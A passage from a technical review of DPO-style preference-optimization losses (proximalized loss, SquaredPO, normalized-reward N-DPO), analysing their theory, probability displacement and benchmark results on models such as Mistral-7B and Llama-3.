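The tie term t is smallest at d = 0 and grows in both directions. If both scores fall together, ℓ stays the same but both tie terms increase. With β = 1 and η = 0.5, the expression is 3.47 for the reference model and 3.71, 4.77 and 9.19 for the three models with a ratio of 20. Its minimum is 3.21, at probabilities of 0.55 for the preferred response, 0.05 for the dispreferred one and 0.40 for the rest. The loss now has a finite minimum, which determines both the gap between the scores and their level.

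Guo and colleagues prove that, at the optimum of the full loss, the probabilities of all unranked responses keep the same proportions to one another as under the reference model. Ranked responses gain probability relative to this baseline if they win more than half their comparisons and lose it if they win less than half. An optimum exists only if the regularizer has enough weight. The proofs also assume that the probability of every response can be adjusted freely, which isn't true of a real network.

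The hyper response only partly preserves this result, because it fixes the total probability of the unranked responses but not how the model divides it among them. For real text, these responses hold nearly all the probability from the start, so one meaningless response could gain much of it without changing the loss. Guo and colleagues consider this a minor weakness because the fixed total caps the probability of each response and most responses start out extremely unlikely, but the cap is close to 1.

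For their main benchmark comparison, Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, and percentages on IFEval and the ARC science questions.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.7 | 4.87 | 2.4 | 51.5 |
| DPO | 18.4 | 5.52 | 19.2 | 61.8 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 5.98 | 25.7 | 55.4 |
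| NCA | 17.2 | 6.03 | 26.4 | 58.6 |
| Proximalized, on pairs | 20.2 | 6.06 | 29.0 | 61.3 |

The new method beat DPO on three of these four tests, by ten points on IFEval. Each figure is the best over five values of β, so small differences between methods mean little. KTO and NCA, which aren't based on the gap alone, also did much better than DPO on IFEval. This fits the view that leaving the level of the scores unconstrained does harm.

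When Pythia-6.9B was trained on Anthropic dialogue data with DPO, its responses became much longer and its win rate dropped, whereas both stayed stable with the proximalized loss. But KTO, which should also be free of the problem, raised the average response length from 114 to 236 and lost 6.6 points. Fixing the level of the scores may therefore not be enough to prevent this failure.

In a harder test, the model trained on single responses instead of pairs, with 99% of the responses labeled good removed. With a regularizer weight of 2.5, it repeated meaningless tokens and won only 5.6% of comparisons, but with a weight of 17.5 it won 57.2%. These results fit the theory that the regularizer needs enough weight, but developers still have to find that weight by trial.

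### SquaredPO and other divergences

Another proposal keeps the form of the DPO loss but changes the penalty from which it is derived. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, replace the KL divergence in the RLHF objective with

D_f = sum over all responses of P_ref(y | x) f(t), where t = P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)

The function f sets the penalty for changing a response's probability by a factor t. For f(t) = t log t, this is the KL divergence. The same cancellation as in DPO then gives the loss

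L = −log σ(β f′(t⁺) − β f′(t⁻))

The derivation works when the optimal model gives every response a probability above zero. For well-behaved functions, this requires f′(t) to go to minus infinity as t approaches zero. Earlier work also required f to be convex, but Pipano and colleagues prove that this isn't necessary.

They then show that the same loss follows from a much weaker objective, which penalizes changes only for the responses in the dataset. The model can therefore move probability to unseen responses without penalty. If an unseen response has at least as high a reward as a ranked one, the optimal model lowers the ranked response's probability at least to the point where f is smallest. For the KL divergence, that point is t = 1/e, or about 0.37. In the running example, the preferred response would end with a probability of 0.15 or less and the dispreferred one with 0.04 or less.

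This gives the condition for resisting displacement: f must have its minimum at t = 1 or above. SquaredPO uses f(t) = ½(log t)², whose minimum is at exactly 1. Its derivative is log(t)/t, so in terms of DPO's scores the loss is

L = −log σ(β(s⁺ exp(−s⁺) − s⁻ exp(−s⁻)))

The condition is necessary, but Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved it sufficient. The loss still sets only one condition per pair. With β = 0.01, the value in their experiments, the loss is 0.68 for the model with probabilities 0.8 and 0.04, 0.59 for the one with 0.2 and 0.01, and 0.02 for the one with 0.02 and 0.001. For a fixed ratio, SquaredPO therefore rewards lower probabilities, which is the opposite of what we want from a loss that fixes the level.

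SquaredPO's benefit may come from how soon it stops pushing the scores apart. Suppose the preferred score stays at 0 and the dispreferred score falls to −6. The value inside SquaredPO's sigmoid is then 24, so the push has practically ended. In DPO with the same β, the value is 0.06, so the push is almost as strong as at the start. Pipano and colleagues explain the benefit differently, describing SquaredPO as DPO with a β that grows as a response becomes less likely, which should pull a falling preferred response back towards its reference probability.

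They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs and had GPT-4 compare the results with the original model. The table gives the win rates, including those of χPO, whose f has its minimum at 0.57.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

After four epochs, the ranking of the three losses matches the position of their minima. However, an unchanged model would score 50%, so SquaredPO avoided damage without improving the summaries much. DPO was slightly ahead after one epoch, though the researchers used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO.

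Preferred responses still lost probability with SquaredPO, but less than with DPO. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch kept losing probability in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. For Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback, the shares were 35.57% and 1.64%. SquaredPO largely stopped this decline in both settings, but the tests of text quality cover only one model and one training dataset.

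### Normalized rewards

The fourth proposal returns to the term Z(x) that cancels in the derivation of DPO. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, argue that this cancellation removes information about responses outside the dataset. A language model's probabilities always add up to 1, so if the two responses in a pair keep the same total, the unseen responses must keep theirs. Their starting point is the penalty

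λ [log((P(y⁺ | x) + P(y⁻ | x)) / (P_ref(y⁺ | x) + P_ref(y⁻ | x)))]²

This is the squared identity penalty from C2-DPO, derived in a different way. It has a practical flaw with long responses, because the more likely response, often the shorter one, dominates the sum. In the earlier example of a 5-token and a 20-token response, the short one has a probability of 0.031 and the long one 0.0008. If the long response became 1,000 times less likely, the sum would fall by only 2.5%.

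Im and colleagues therefore replace each probability with its per-token geometric mean, which is 0.5 for the short response and 0.7 for the long one. The same fall in the long response's probability then lowers the sum by 17%. They also average DPO's log-probabilities over tokens and call the combined method N-DPO.

This change undermines the original argument, because per-token means aren't shares of a total probability. If training moved the two means to 0.4 and 0.8, their sum would still be 1.2 and the penalty would be zero, but the actual probability of the two responses would have fallen by about a third, from 0.032 to 0.022. N-DPO holds the sum of the means constant, but the probability of unseen responses can still change.

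The main experiment trained three models on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change, in points, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate before training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| Win rate, DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| Win rate, N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |
| Change on other tests, DPO | −2.8 | −3.3 | −1.6 |
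| Change on other tests, N-DPO | −1.0 | +3.0 | +0.7 |

N-DPO did better than DPO on both measures for all three models. The paper's abstract claims a relative gain of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama, but the gain calculated from these win rates is 15%.

The penalty seems to contribute only part of the gain. In an ablation, Im and colleagues set λ to zero and kept the length averaging. Restoring the penalty raised the win rate by 1.9 points on Mistral, 0.9 on Llama and 0.7 on OLMo. On Llama, length-averaged DPO without the penalty scored 28.5%, above N-DPO's 25.0% in the main table. But N-DPO scored 29.4% on Llama in the ablation, so scores from the two tables can't be compared closely.

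Im and colleagues also found that when Llama was trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop in each response was typically about 10. A few tokens accounted for much of the displacement, which may explain why a model can write better while its preferred responses become less likely. N-DPO greatly reduced these extreme drops on Llama and kept the likelihood of preferred responses roughly stable.

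The other two models don't show the same pattern. With N-DPO, the average log-probability per token fell by 0.48 on Mistral and 0.38 on OLMo, compared with 0.30 and 0.16 with DPO. The learning rates selected for N-DPO were about three times as high, which may explain the larger drops. N-DPO still produced better results on both models, so its advantage there can't simply come from keeping probabilities closer to the reference model.
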